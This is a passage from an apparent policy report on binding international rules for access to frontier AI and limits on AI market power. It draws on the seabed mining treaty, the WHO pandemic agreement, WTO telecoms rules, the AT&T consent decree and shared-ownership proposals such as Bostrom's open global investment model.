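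The convention gave an International Seabed Authority the power to license all mining and limited how much any one country could claim. The companies that a state sponsored could not together hold more than 2% of the seabed open to such claims, or more than 30% (120,000 square kilometres) of any circle of 400,000 square kilometres around a new site. France had pushed for limits of this kind because it expected American companies to dominate. The limits apply to each sponsoring state, not each company, so a similar cap on AI computing power would count OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together because all three are American.

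Every applicant also had to survey enough seabed for two mines of equal value. The Authority would choose one of the two sites and reserve it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that all the member states would own jointly, much as states jointly owned the Intelsat satellites. The Authority did not have to find good sites itself, because a company that offered a poor site risked being left with it.

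The Enterprise would have had a site but no equipment, so the convention also required licensed companies to supply their technology on fair and reasonable commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market. Each mining contract had to include this duty, which lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. A developing country that wanted to mine a reserved site had similar rights.

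President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the convention. He objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, limits on production, and a decision-making system that did not guarantee the United States enough influence. Britain and West Germany did not sign it either. By late 1993, 60 states had ratified it, enough to bring it into force a year later, but almost all were developing countries, which would have had to pay for an Authority with nobody to license.

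In July 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that rewrote the mining rules before they took effect. It cancelled the compulsory transfer of technology, so the Enterprise and developing countries would have to buy the technology they needed on the open market or get it through joint ventures. If that failed, the Authority could ask companies and their governments to cooperate, as long as this respected intellectual property. The agreement also removed the production limits and no longer obliged states to finance the Enterprise's first mine. It kept the limits on area and the rule about offering two sites, which restrict how much seabed a country can take but don't require any company to hand its equipment to a competitor.

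Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, and The Metals Company, based in Canada, applied within days through its American subsidiary. The treaty's history is an imperfect test of compulsory sharing, because metal prices had fallen by the 1990s and nobody was mining commercially. Even so, the transfer rule had kept out the countries whose companies it was meant to bind, and those countries got most of what they wanted by holding out for a dozen years.

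### Vaccines in exchange for viruses

A more recent agreement offers leading companies something they need in return for wider access to their products. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus, because foreign companies used them to make vaccines that most Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed on a framework for pandemic influenza. The framework is not a treaty, but under it the WHO signs binding contracts with vaccine makers. The companies get virus samples and promise part of their vaccine production, typically about a tenth, if there is a flu pandemic. There has been none since, so nobody knows whether governments would allow the vaccines to be exported.

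COVID-19 made the question urgent because rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which would extend this kind of exchange to other diseases. Under Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would set aside for the WHO 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease as it produces them, donating at least half of that share and offering the rest at affordable prices. A company making 100 million doses a month would donate at least 10 million and reserve up to 10 million more for the WHO to buy. The WHO would distribute them according to risk and need.

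Governments found it harder to agree on sharing the technology itself. The Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), an academic newsletter on these talks, calls this the final point of contention, with some countries insisting on a strictly voluntary approach and others wanting stronger obligations. The voluntary side largely won. Under Article 11, governments are to promote technology transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote in the text published by WHO (2025) defines as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms". They need only encourage patent holders to waive royalties or keep them reasonable during a pandemic. A company may therefore have to give up some of its doses, but not the method for making them unless it chooses to.

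Dose sharing is not in force either. Negotiators left the details to an annex, and no country can sign the agreement until the WHO's members adopt that annex. Negotiators had hoped to finish it in May 2026 but did not. The agreement refers to "participating" manufacturers but does not require any company to participate. Whether companies must share doses therefore depends largely on whether they have to sign a contract before using the samples and sequence data.

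When talks resumed in September, most developing countries said that companies must sign a contract to get pathogen data (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). African countries want regional centres to control the data and release it only to companies that have signed with the WHO. The EU opposes such standard contracts, and its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised the "transactional approach" behind them. Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied: "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to." Companies have little reason to sign a contract if they can get the data without one, but requiring every researcher to sign first may delay a vaccine for everyone.

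Negotiators were also still discussing which pathogens the system would cover and which laboratories and databases would take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). When a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November, governments reaffirmed their aim of finishing the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The negotiators reported "significant progress" on how to share the benefits and planned three more rounds between January and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*).

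The United States took no part in the final negotiations on the agreement and will not be bound by it, as BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reported in April 2025. The contracts are a partial way around this, since Pfizer or Moderna could sign one with the WHO without their government joining the agreement. But a company can deliver only what its government allows it to export. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign customers even though they had valid contracts.

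### Why some rules held

The table compares these agreements on four points that help explain which worked. "Leading state" means the state whose companies the rule would have affected most. The exception is the telecoms row, where it means the United States, which had the strongest economy but whose companies were the complainants.

| Agreement | One sector? | A market that members wanted to enter? | Tribunal | Leading state | Result |
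|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havana Charter, Chapter V (1948) | No | Yes | ITO findings, without sanctions | United States did not ratify | Never in force |
| UN Set (1980) | No | No | None | Accepted it as voluntary | Advice |
| WTO competition talks (1996–2004) | No | Already open to members | WTO panels, for written laws only | United States doubtful | Dropped |
| EU competition law (from 1951) | No | Yes | Court of Justice | Members agreed | In force |
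| Telecoms Reference Paper (1997) | Yes | Yes | WTO panels | United States in favour | Enforced against Mexico |
| Seabed technology transfer (1982) | Yes | Yes, mining sites | Special sea-law chamber | United States refused | Cancelled in 1994 |
| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Yes | No, but companies want samples | Arbitration only by consent | United States absent | Annex unfinished |

Two successes are too few to prove which condition mattered most. The EU regime covers nearly the whole economy, so a rule need not be limited to one sector. But a narrow subject makes agreement easier among states less closely united than the EU's members. Telephone engineers already knew what it meant to connect two networks, so governments could write that into a page or two without first agreeing on a theory of monopoly. Training AI models is a single sector, but customers use the models in nearly every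 sector, so negotiators would have to decide whether they were regulating the training or the use.

Access to a market gives governments a reason to join an agreement and later to comply with it. Mexico sold most of its exports to the United States, so even the possibility of American tariffs was serious. A small country that won a case against the United States would have no such leverage. Antigua and Barbuda won one over online gambling in 2005, and two years later WTO arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights. The two governments have never settled the dispute. The case concerned a service that companies in a very small state sold over the internet, so it is at least as good a guide as Mexico's to how a Caribbean country would fare in a dispute with the United States over AI.

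The WTO's tribunal has also become weaker since then. Its Appellate Body lost the ability to hear cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody will hear. Some members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not. A new AI rule that relied on WTO panels would therefore work against the United States, home to most leading developers, only if the US government chose to comply.

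The failed efforts most often lacked the leading state's consent, and the telecoms agreement shows what can produce it. In the mid-1990s American carriers paid foreign telephone companies about $5 billion a year more than they received from them, because Americans made more international calls than they got and foreign monopolies charged high prices to complete them. The United States pressed for rules on dominant firms because its carriers were buying from these monopolies. The Reference Paper promised cheaper calls abroad and required little change at home, where the United States had already broken up its own telephone monopoly. In frontier AI, American companies are the sellers, and the customers who would gain most from such rules mostly live in countries that cannot compel the United States to sign.

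## How would a binding rule on market power or access work?

A treaty on dominant AI firms would probably have to restrain an American or Chinese company and still be worth signing for that company's government. Drafters would have to decide which firms the treaty covers, what it requires of them, who enforces it, and when a government may set it aside for national security. No published proposal seems to settle all of these questions for a binding rule against monopoly, though several settle some of them.

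### The nearest proposals

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose the fullest set of tools against monopoly. They divide the industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and would regulate each with the kind of law that America developed for railways and telephone companies. Such law sets the terms of business in advance, whereas an antitrust case begins after the harm. They think the industry's structure is stable enough to regulate now, even though AI changes quickly.

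Their tools belong to American domestic law, as does the proposal in the law article *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* to amend the Sherman Act for the AI age. Von Thun and Hanley, in *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, think regulators in the EU, Britain and the United States already have many of the powers they need, including rules that would force technology giants to give fair access to their infrastructure. None of these measures obliges one state to protect another state's customers.

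*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written partly by people who worked for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, outlines four possible bodies. One, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and passes it on to countries the market serves badly. It could charge poorer countries less, arrange deeper access than companies normally give, and help to train people and build infrastructure. The model is Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines. But the Collaborative would get existing AI by contract, and a developer could refuse to sell. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would achieve much where skills and infrastructure are missing.

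The proposal with the strongest enforcement is Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes four institutions:

- National regulators would check the largest training runs.
- An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common standards and monitor them.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries that meet those standards import large numbers of advanced chips.
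- The United States and its allies would build frontier AI in a joint project with companies.

Belfield wants the agency to promote access as well as safety, but the standards it would enforce concern dangerous AI, and he leaves antitrust aside. A company could therefore pass every inspection while owning the only frontier model in the world.

### Which firms the rule would cover

Competition law would start from market share, but in AI the relevant market is hard to define. A developer might have 30% of sales worldwide and 80% in one country. A 50% threshold might also cover neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, though together they earn most of the revenue.

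A lead in capability is closer to what people fear. A rule could apply once a developer's best model had been ahead of every rival's for six months. Going by Epoch AI's index, it would have covered OpenAI from September 2023, six months after GPT-4 came out, until rivals caught up around the following spring. It would have covered OpenAI again only briefly, in June 2026, at the end of a very narrow lead. But a company could easily evade the rule by keeping its best model in-house, as it would if it were using that model to pull ahead.

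Chips are harder to hide. Belfield suggests that a registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A rule could then apply to any firm with, say, 30% of the world's AI computing power. Google, with about a quarter, would be just below that threshold. The count would have to include rented computing power, or the rule would miss OpenAI and Anthropic. This trigger has the advantage of catching Davidson's imagined company early, while it was still buying up the world's chips.

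Most proposed AI treaties use a different measure, the amount of computation used to train a single model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed these proposals and found starting thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. By Belfield's figures, GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, so the strictest threshold would cover even GPT-2, which is now obsolete. The thresholds also need frequent revision, since better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. One proposal has governments meet every year to revise them, and some researchers want changes every couple of months. National parliaments can't approve treaty changes that often, so a committee would need the power to change the thresholds.

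A training threshold cannot identify a monopolist, because it covers every developer at the frontier, whether there are ten or one. That breadth is an advantage for a rule on access, because a hospital that loses its AI supplier overnight has the same problem whatever the supplier's market share. It would therefore make sense to apply access duties to all frontier developers and reserve heavier duties, such as licensing or limits on buying chips, for a firm with a very large share of computing power.

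### What the rule would require

The oldest duty on utilities is to serve everyone on equal terms. American railways and telephone companies had to publish their prices and charge every customer the published rate. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that equal access is of little use without equal pricing, because a firm can always quote an unwanted customer an impossibly high price. They would apply these duties to cloud computing, to the connections through which other companies use a model, and to chips while they are scarce.

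Requiring developers to charge the same price in every country could hurt poor countries, which may get discounts today. A treaty could instead forbid developers from charging foreign customers more than domestic ones. This would stop discrimination against foreign customers but not monopoly pricing, since a firm could overcharge everyone equally.

To stop that, regulators would have to set prices, as the telecoms rules did by requiring "cost-oriented" rates. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and one cent to answer each request. If customers send two trillion requests during its life, training adds half a cent to the cost of each request, so the price should be at least 1.5 cents. If they send one trillion, it should be at least 2 cents. The regulator would have to forecast demand for a product that may be obsolete within a year, and decide whether the price can also cover the cost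 of failed experiments.

A far simpler rule would require a developer, or its government, to warn customers perhaps 90 days before withdrawing a model. This would place little burden on the developer, and customers could tell without economic analysis whether it had complied. But notice helps only if customers have an alternative. While open-weight models are only a few months behind, most businesses could use the 90 days to move to one. If a single firm were years ahead, customers would have no comparable model to switch to and could only use the time to prepare to work without one.

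Interoperability rules make it easier to switch providers. Telephone companies, for example, have to let customers keep their numbers when they leave. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a similar standard for connecting software to any developer's AI model, so that a company could switch from OpenAI to Google without rewriting its programs. They also suggest that competitors could be required to improve a shared model together while each kept its own data. A connection standard is probably the easiest duty for countries to agree on, because it takes no technology away from anyone. It would matter most for personal agents, where lock-in is the most likely route to dominance.

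Separating businesses goes much further. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods made by companies in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the principle to cloud computing, so Google could not both rent out computers and sell Gemini. They like this remedy because it is easy to police, since regulators only need to check whether a company owns the forbidden business. A separate cloud company could still turn customers away, so they would keep the equal-access duty too.

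The United States seems very unlikely to let a treaty break up Google. A narrower rule might have better prospects. It could require states to forbid exclusive supply contracts for advanced chips and to review any purchase that took one buyer above a set share of world output. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* recommends limits on supplier deals and closer scrutiny of mergers between suppliers and customers, but within American law. An international version would need agreement only from the few governments whose companies design and make the chips. It would also address political power, which equal prices do not, because a firm that cannot corner the supply of chips will find it harder to get far ahead.

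### What happened when AT&T had to share

Compulsory licensing is the duty with the best evidence, which comes from AT&T's 1956 settlement with the US Justice Department. The department had sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made more than 90% of America's telephone equipment. The settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries. The licenses covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force, including patents from AT&T's Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor.

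*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses patent citations to measure the effect. A new patent cites the earlier ones it builds on, so a rise in citations from other companies suggests that more inventors were using Bell's work. To separate the decree's effect from the general growth of research, the published version (Watzinger and colleagues, 2020) compares Bell's patents with other companies' closely matched patents, which stayed under ordinary terms.

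In the first five years, other companies' citations of the freed Bell patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in all. That is roughly one extra citation for every eight patents, but Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the resulting inventions were worth up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their use of Bell's patents by 32%, against 6% for large, old companies, which suggests that small firms had found it hardest to negotiate a licence.

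The gains came entirely from outside the telephone equipment industry, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use the patents for free and still have no customers. After the 1984 break-up, inventors filed about 19% more patents a year in the technologies Bell worked in, relative to similar technologies where it was absent. That estimate is uncertain (the plausible range is 7% to 31%), but it suggests that opening the market increased invention where free patents had not.

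A licence to copy an AI model would therefore do little for a company that could not get chips or reach users through the phones and messaging services that a few firms control. It might help a great deal in fields that the developer had ignored.

The comparison has limits. Bell's licences gave permission to use inventions that were already public, whereas a model's parameters are secret, and whoever receives a copy keeps it for good, including any dangerous abilities. Bell's patents also stayed useful for years, while a model licensed today may be outdated before a start-up can build a business on it. To stay useful, a licence would have to cover future models, which would give the developer less reason to make them. Bell cut its own research only slightly, but Watzinger and colleagues think this was because regulators guaranteed the company a return on its investment, a guarantee no AI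 developer has.

The decree also shows how national security concerns can protect a dominant firm. The Justice Department wanted the break-up, but the Defense Department lobbied against it because it considered Bell vital to the country's defence.

### Who would enforce it

Under the telecoms model, governments answer to a tribunal for their companies' conduct. This needs no new bureaucracy, but the Mexican case took years to settle. An international agency could act faster if it had its own staff and information.

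An agency could check whether countries have and enforce adequate rules, as bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization do, or it could check sites itself, as the IAEA does for nuclear sites. Belfield prefers the second approach for AI, with remote checks of the largest data centres and, eventually, inspections. He accepts that this would take a long time, since the IAEA agreed its standard inspection arrangements only in the early 1970s, at least 13 years after its founding.

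An access rule would need much less inspection than a safety rule. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has trained a dangerous model, but customers know when the service stops or the price doubles, so the agency could wait for complaints. It would need to count chips only to enforce the limits on computing power.

Punishing a violation is harder. In Belfield's scheme, a country that breaks the rules loses the right to import advanced chips. New generations of chips replace old ones so quickly that a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. But this sanction works best against countries that buy chips, and an access rule mainly has to bind the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips.

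Belfield also discusses chips that would run properly only while they kept receiving signed permission from an outside issuer. That might stop smuggling, but the issuer could switch off another country's computers, which would add to the dependence that an access rule is meant to reduce.

A gentler model is the IAEA's reserve of uranium fuel in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a member whose normal supply has failed for exceptional reasons. Ho and colleagues mention this bank as a precedent for an international body holding a powerful technology. An AI equivalent could keep copies of slightly older models in several countries, with enough computers to run them for hospitals and public offices that had lost their supplier. This would make a cut-off much less harmful, but developers would have to trust the reserve's security, and their governments would have to allow the deposit.

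### The June order under a simple access rule

The US order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, makes a good test. Imagine that the United States had already joined a treaty with the following rule:

*Each state shall ensure that developers based in its territory supply customers in other member states on terms no worse than those for customers at home, and that neither the developer nor the government withdraws a frontier model from them without 90 days' notice. A state may depart from this rule to protect its essential security.*

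The rule has no market-share trigger because a rule covering only dominant firms would have exempted Anthropic, which was level with OpenAI in June. It imposes duties on governments as well as companies because the refusal in June came from the US government.

The order clearly broke the first sentence by singling out foreigners. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everybody, which briefly treated all customers alike, but American organisations then got Mythos 5 back first. The notice duty alone would have made the order pointless, because the department lifted the controls after 18 days, long before the 90 days had passed.

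Everything then depends on the security exception, and on its exact words.

| Exception | Who decides | Likely result for the June order |
|---|---|---|
| The state may take any action "it considers necessary" for its essential security | The state itself | Lawful once the United States invokes the exception |
| The same words, but only in war or another "emergency in international relations" | The state judges what is necessary, and a tribunal judges whether there is an emergency | Probably unlawful, unless Washington could prove an emergency |
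| The action must be necessary, and no milder one would do | A tribunal | Probably unlawful as a ban by nationality, though a narrower restriction might survive |
| The state may suspend access at once, but must give reasons within days and stop after 30 days unless the other members agree | The state first, then the members | Lawful for its 18 days, with the reasons disclosed |

The second version follows the security clause in world trade law. For decades the United States has held that a government alone decides what this clause allows. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed, accepting Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine only after checking that there was an emergency between the two countries. In 2022 other panels found that American steel tariffs failed this test, as did American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong, despite the quarrel with China. The United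 States rejected the rulings and appealed to the defunct Appellate Body.

The third version resembles a clause in a 1956 treaty between the United States and Nicaragua, which allowed measures "necessary" for essential security but left out the words "it considers". In 1986 the International Court of Justice relied on that omission to judge for itself whether American measures were necessary, and ruled against the United States.

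In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models also did what had alarmed officials. These tests would matter a great deal under the third version, because a tribunal could conclude from them that cutting off foreigners had prevented nothing. Under the first version, the tribunal would not consider the tests.

The United States would be very unlikely to sign the third version, but the first would have made no difference in June. Even with the best wording, a ruling would come years after an 18-day shutdown had ended.

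The fourth version would allow an emergency order but set rules for what follows. Under it, Britain and the EU would have learned within days why their agencies had lost access. The 30-day limit would stop a temporary measure from quietly becoming permanent, but it would also have to cover informal control of the kind that outlasted the June order. This protection is much weaker than guaranteed access, but a government worried about its own secrets might accept it.

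### Would Washington or Beijing sign?

The current US administration would almost certainly reject a binding international rule. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The White House Accord a year later was voluntary and purely domestic. The previous administration was more open, and signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which is binding but consists of broad principles.

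A binding rule on access could still benefit the United States. Since July 2025, Washington has promoted exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, so that other countries build on American technology instead of Chinese. Customers who fear another sudden cutoff like the one in June have a reason to buy elsewhere, so a credible promise not to cut off allies without warning would make American AI easier to sell. The same rule could protect American companies, which depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for their chips. However, Washington can make such promises to favoured allies one at a time and keep the freedom to withdraw them.

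China's public position sounds much more favourable. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China also led a 2024 UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Because China trails in frontier AI, it would gain from a right to buy American chips and models on equal terms. Washington would therefore refuse any version of the rule that included China, since American export controls exist largely to deny it the best chips.

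China might be less supportive if the rule also restricted its own government. A WTO-style tribunal with the power to review security decisions could review Chinese orders too. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, note that China declined to sign even a non-binding text on military AI.

A treaty among American allies is more plausible than a global one. It would cover most of the customers who lost access in June, but leave out many of the countries with the fewest alternatives.

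### What other countries can threaten

Countries that cannot persuade Washington might put pressure on it. According to Belfield, companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making advanced chips. Many steps depend on one to three companies. If the other four governments acted together, they could slow American AI development within a year or two.

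US allies may be unwilling to use their position in the chip supply chain against the United States. Belfield suggests that they could threaten to build a rival project, but doubts how credible this is, because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence against China. Allies also depend on technology made there. ASML, for example, gets the light sources for its most advanced machines from a subsidiary in California. Their role in the supply chain gives these countries a good claim to a seat in the negotiations, but they could not withhold supplies without hurting themselves badly.

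Market access is the other source of pressure. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have proposed that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members use their combined market as leverage, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Companies could sell there only if they let independent testers examine their models before release and accepted outside audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and report incidents to each other. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on a common programme before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

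Countries that pool their markets can more easily impose rules that a developer pays for largely once, such as tests, published terms or a common connection standard, than low prices, which cost it more with every country that joins. Suppose a developer earns $30 million a year in each of ten small countries. If an audit costs it $50 million, no single country can make it comply. But one audit satisfies all ten countries, which together are worth $300 million, so the developer pays. If the countries instead demand cheap access that costs the developer $50 million in each, the total is $500 million, and the developer is still better off leaving.

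A larger group would also be harder for the United States to punish than the EU alone, though in 2025 Washington raised tariffs on almost every country at once. The group would have to hold together even though each member would be tempted to make a private deal, as Indian states were with the East India Company.

LaForge and Orr's conditions concern safety, and so does the wider campaign they describe. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. An agency created to test models would not automatically have a say over who can use them. The IAEA both carries out inspections and helps countries with nuclear power, because countries without nuclear weapons wanted that help in return for accepting inspections. Ho and colleagues suggest a similar exchange, in which countries that join a system of regulation would be rewarded with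 access to an international body's AI. Middle powers that want an access rule would probably do best to ask for it while governments are still deciding what the agency is for.

### The case against a treaty

McBride and Thierer, who study technology policy, think the United States should refuse any binding limits on its AI industry. They argue that authoritarian governments would sign and cheat, or stay out and use the time to catch up. In their view, states break promises when they feel threatened, and a treaty would mainly restrain those that take law seriously. They also argue that nobody agrees on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, and that checking compliance would require access to company secrets that neither firms nor governments would allow.

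Belfield responds to similar criticisms of an AI agency. He argues that although software is easy to hide, the data centres that train frontier models are enormous, need as much power as a city, and belong to perhaps five to ten companies. He also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, noting that 178 of the UN's 193 members have joined it. His response is stronger on inspection than on cheating, since nuclear inspectors have not stopped every determined government.

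An access rule avoids some of these problems. Its drafters would have to define only a notice period or a price comparison, not safety, and customers would do most of the checking. McBride and Thierer's worry about rivals remains serious, because a duty to sell or license AI to everyone would help America's adversaries. Limiting the treaty to allies would reduce that risk, as would requiring firms to keep supplying a service but not to hand over the model.

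They also think American leadership is good for the rest of the world, because the likely alternative is Chinese leadership. Many governments would agree. But they wrote this in January 2025, before the June order showed allies that they could lose access to American models overnight. A government can prefer American AI to Chinese AI and still want a written promise about when its access may be cut off.

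The sceptics' strongest argument is that a treaty cannot make a powerful state act against what it sees as its own security. No wording would have forced the Commerce Department to switch Fable back on. At most, a treaty could have put political pressure on Washington by requiring it to explain the order to its allies and renew the ban publicly.

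## Would shared ownership or a joint international project do better?

Some researchers propose changing who owns advanced AI instead of regulating its present owners by treaty. If foreigners held shares in the leading company, or several governments ran the leading project together, outsiders would get some of the profits and perhaps some say in decisions.

### Selling shares to the world

Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies should keep developing AGI but that people and governments everywhere should be able to buy into them. His model has five features:

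- People and institutions in many countries hold shares.
- Safeguards make it hard for any government to seize the company.
- The company governs itself more strictly than an ordinary corporation, for example with a board that meets more often.
- It follows rules for responsible AI set by its government, or works in partnership with that government.
- States add international agreements as far as these are useful and feasible.

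The model can have several companies, much like the present industry, or just one. Bostrom's most detailed example has a single American firm, which he calls AGI Corp. The US government could help it get far ahead by subsidising it, restricting its rivals' access to chips and waiving antitrust law while it bought those rivals. This version would deliberately create a monopoly, because a single developer might find it easier to slow down for safety. Bostrom doesn't say which version he prefers.

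Foreign investors would need to believe that Washington would not take the company once it became very valuable. Bostrom suggests pledges and treaties against nationalisation, and data centres spread over several countries. He also describes a remote switch that would let the data centres run only while enough of a group of countries kept sending them coded signals, so that two-thirds of the countries together could stop the company but no single country could.

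These safeguards also weaken the home government's control over a company that tries to rule. Bostrom would leave the government its power to regulate, so it could still ban a product or halt the development of a new model. A dangerous project would then go ahead only if both the company and the government agreed.

Bostrom thinks shared ownership would be easier to adopt than a nationalised project or one run jointly by states. It relies on property and company law that courts already enforce, and private investors supply most of the money. AI executives and their backers, who would probably fight nationalisation, could keep their companies. Much of the model already exists, since Alphabet and Meta shares trade on the stock market.

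He also considers it fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the global Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. An American project in which all Americans had equal stakes would score about 0.96, while he estimates that the world's existing share ownership is slightly less unequal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

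That comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because it assumes that people would own the AI company in the same proportions as they own shares in general. But founders and early investors hold large stakes in several leading developers. Most people in poor countries own no shares and would get nothing directly unless their governments or charities bought some for them, as Bostrom hopes.

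### What 2% of a company buys

Suppose a pension fund owns 2% of a company worth $1 trillion. Its stake is worth $20 billion, and if the company triples in value the fund gains $40 billion. With one vote per share, the fund has only 2% of the votes, so it can't decide anything unless many other shareholders agree.

The fund may well have a smaller share of the votes than of the company. In Bostrom's example, the company issues shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the 1-vote shares, while the others might go to founders and to citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI. Suppose there are 900 million shares with 1 vote, 90 million with 10 and 10 million with 1,000, all worth $1,000 each. If the fund's 20 million shares are 1-vote shares, it owns 2% of the company but has 0.17% of the votes. The holders of the 1,000-vote shares own 1% of the company and have 85%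 of the votes.

Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, and would ideally spread votes as widely as profits. But founders tend to insist on keeping control. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its shares. People who invest through index funds usually don't vote, because the fund managers vote on their behalf. Three American fund managers cast about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies, an arrangement Bostrom compares to voters electing representatives.

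Voting rights in a company also don't guarantee access to its AI, because shareholders can't overrule an order from the company's government. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, invested in Anthropic in 2025, but users in Singapore lost access to Fable in June 2026 along with everyone else.

Shares are a better defence against high prices. If an AI monopolist overcharged its customers by $500 billion a year, a country that made 1% of the purchases would lose $5 billion. If the country also owned 1% of the company, it would get most of that back as profit, after American tax. Norway could protect itself this way, since its oil fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. A country without savings to invest would pay the high prices and get nothing back.

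The Windfall Clause would help such countries without requiring them to invest. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020 that AI developers make a binding promise, long before they are rich, to give away part of any profits that reach a substantial fraction of the world's output. With a threshold of 1%, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed about $1.2 trillion, which no company has come near. Developers may sign more readily because they don't expect to pay. But a company that rich might also be powerful enough to break its promise, and the people who received the money would gain no vote and no right to use the AI.

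### Objections to open investment

Some critics doubt that shareholders could rely on their rights. China limits foreign investment and interferes heavily in its companies, and even the US government might break a promise not to nationalise something so valuable. Bostrom replies that this makes the model less likely in some countries but not less desirable. He adds that foreigners still buy American bonds, which suggests they trust the United States to honour its financial commitments.

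American law does protect foreign shareholders better than it protects foreign allies. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and foreigners can sue for the money, whereas Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. Britain helped build the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt promised Churchill in writing that full cooperation would continue after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology. Still, emergency laws let the president freeze foreigners' assets, so shareholders from a rival country such as China would be the least secure. They are also the people Bostrom most needs to reassure if the model is to calm international rivalry.

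Another complaint is that the model changes little and does nothing about AI that escapes control or helps terrorists. He replies that the model settles only who owns the companies, and that governments would still have to regulate them, much as they regulate other industries. He accepts that anyone who wants to stop AGI altogether needs a different plan.

Critics also object that founders and early investors would become extremely rich even though, in the critics' view, they raised the risk of a catastrophe by joining the race. He thinks it would be wrong to punish people retroactively for investing under the existing rules. The model would be compatible with higher taxes on the very rich, such as an extra ten percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, but not with rates close to 100%.

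The objection most relevant to monopoly is that the people who run the company could use its AI for themselves, even against their own shareholders. He points out that government officials abuse their positions too, so the objection counts against the model only if company executives are worse. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers a single government project, but a weaker one to someone who prefers several competing companies, because customers and officials can turn to a rival if one company's leaders misbehave.

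### How Intelsat shared a satellite monopoly

Governments have jointly run a valuable new technology before, partly to avoid a private monopoly. In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all of America's international telephone calls, told regulators it wanted to build a satellite system. Officials expected the system to serve mainly the busy routes between the United States and Europe. The satellites AT&T was developing needed expensive ground stations, which would have kept out poor countries that the US government wanted to win over before the Soviet Union did.

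Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar, traces how these worries, and the wish for a quick success in space, led to an international organisation. A U.S. congressional committee report gave a different reason, that individual companies were unwilling to take the financial risk. AT&T seems to have been willing, though perhaps not for a global system.

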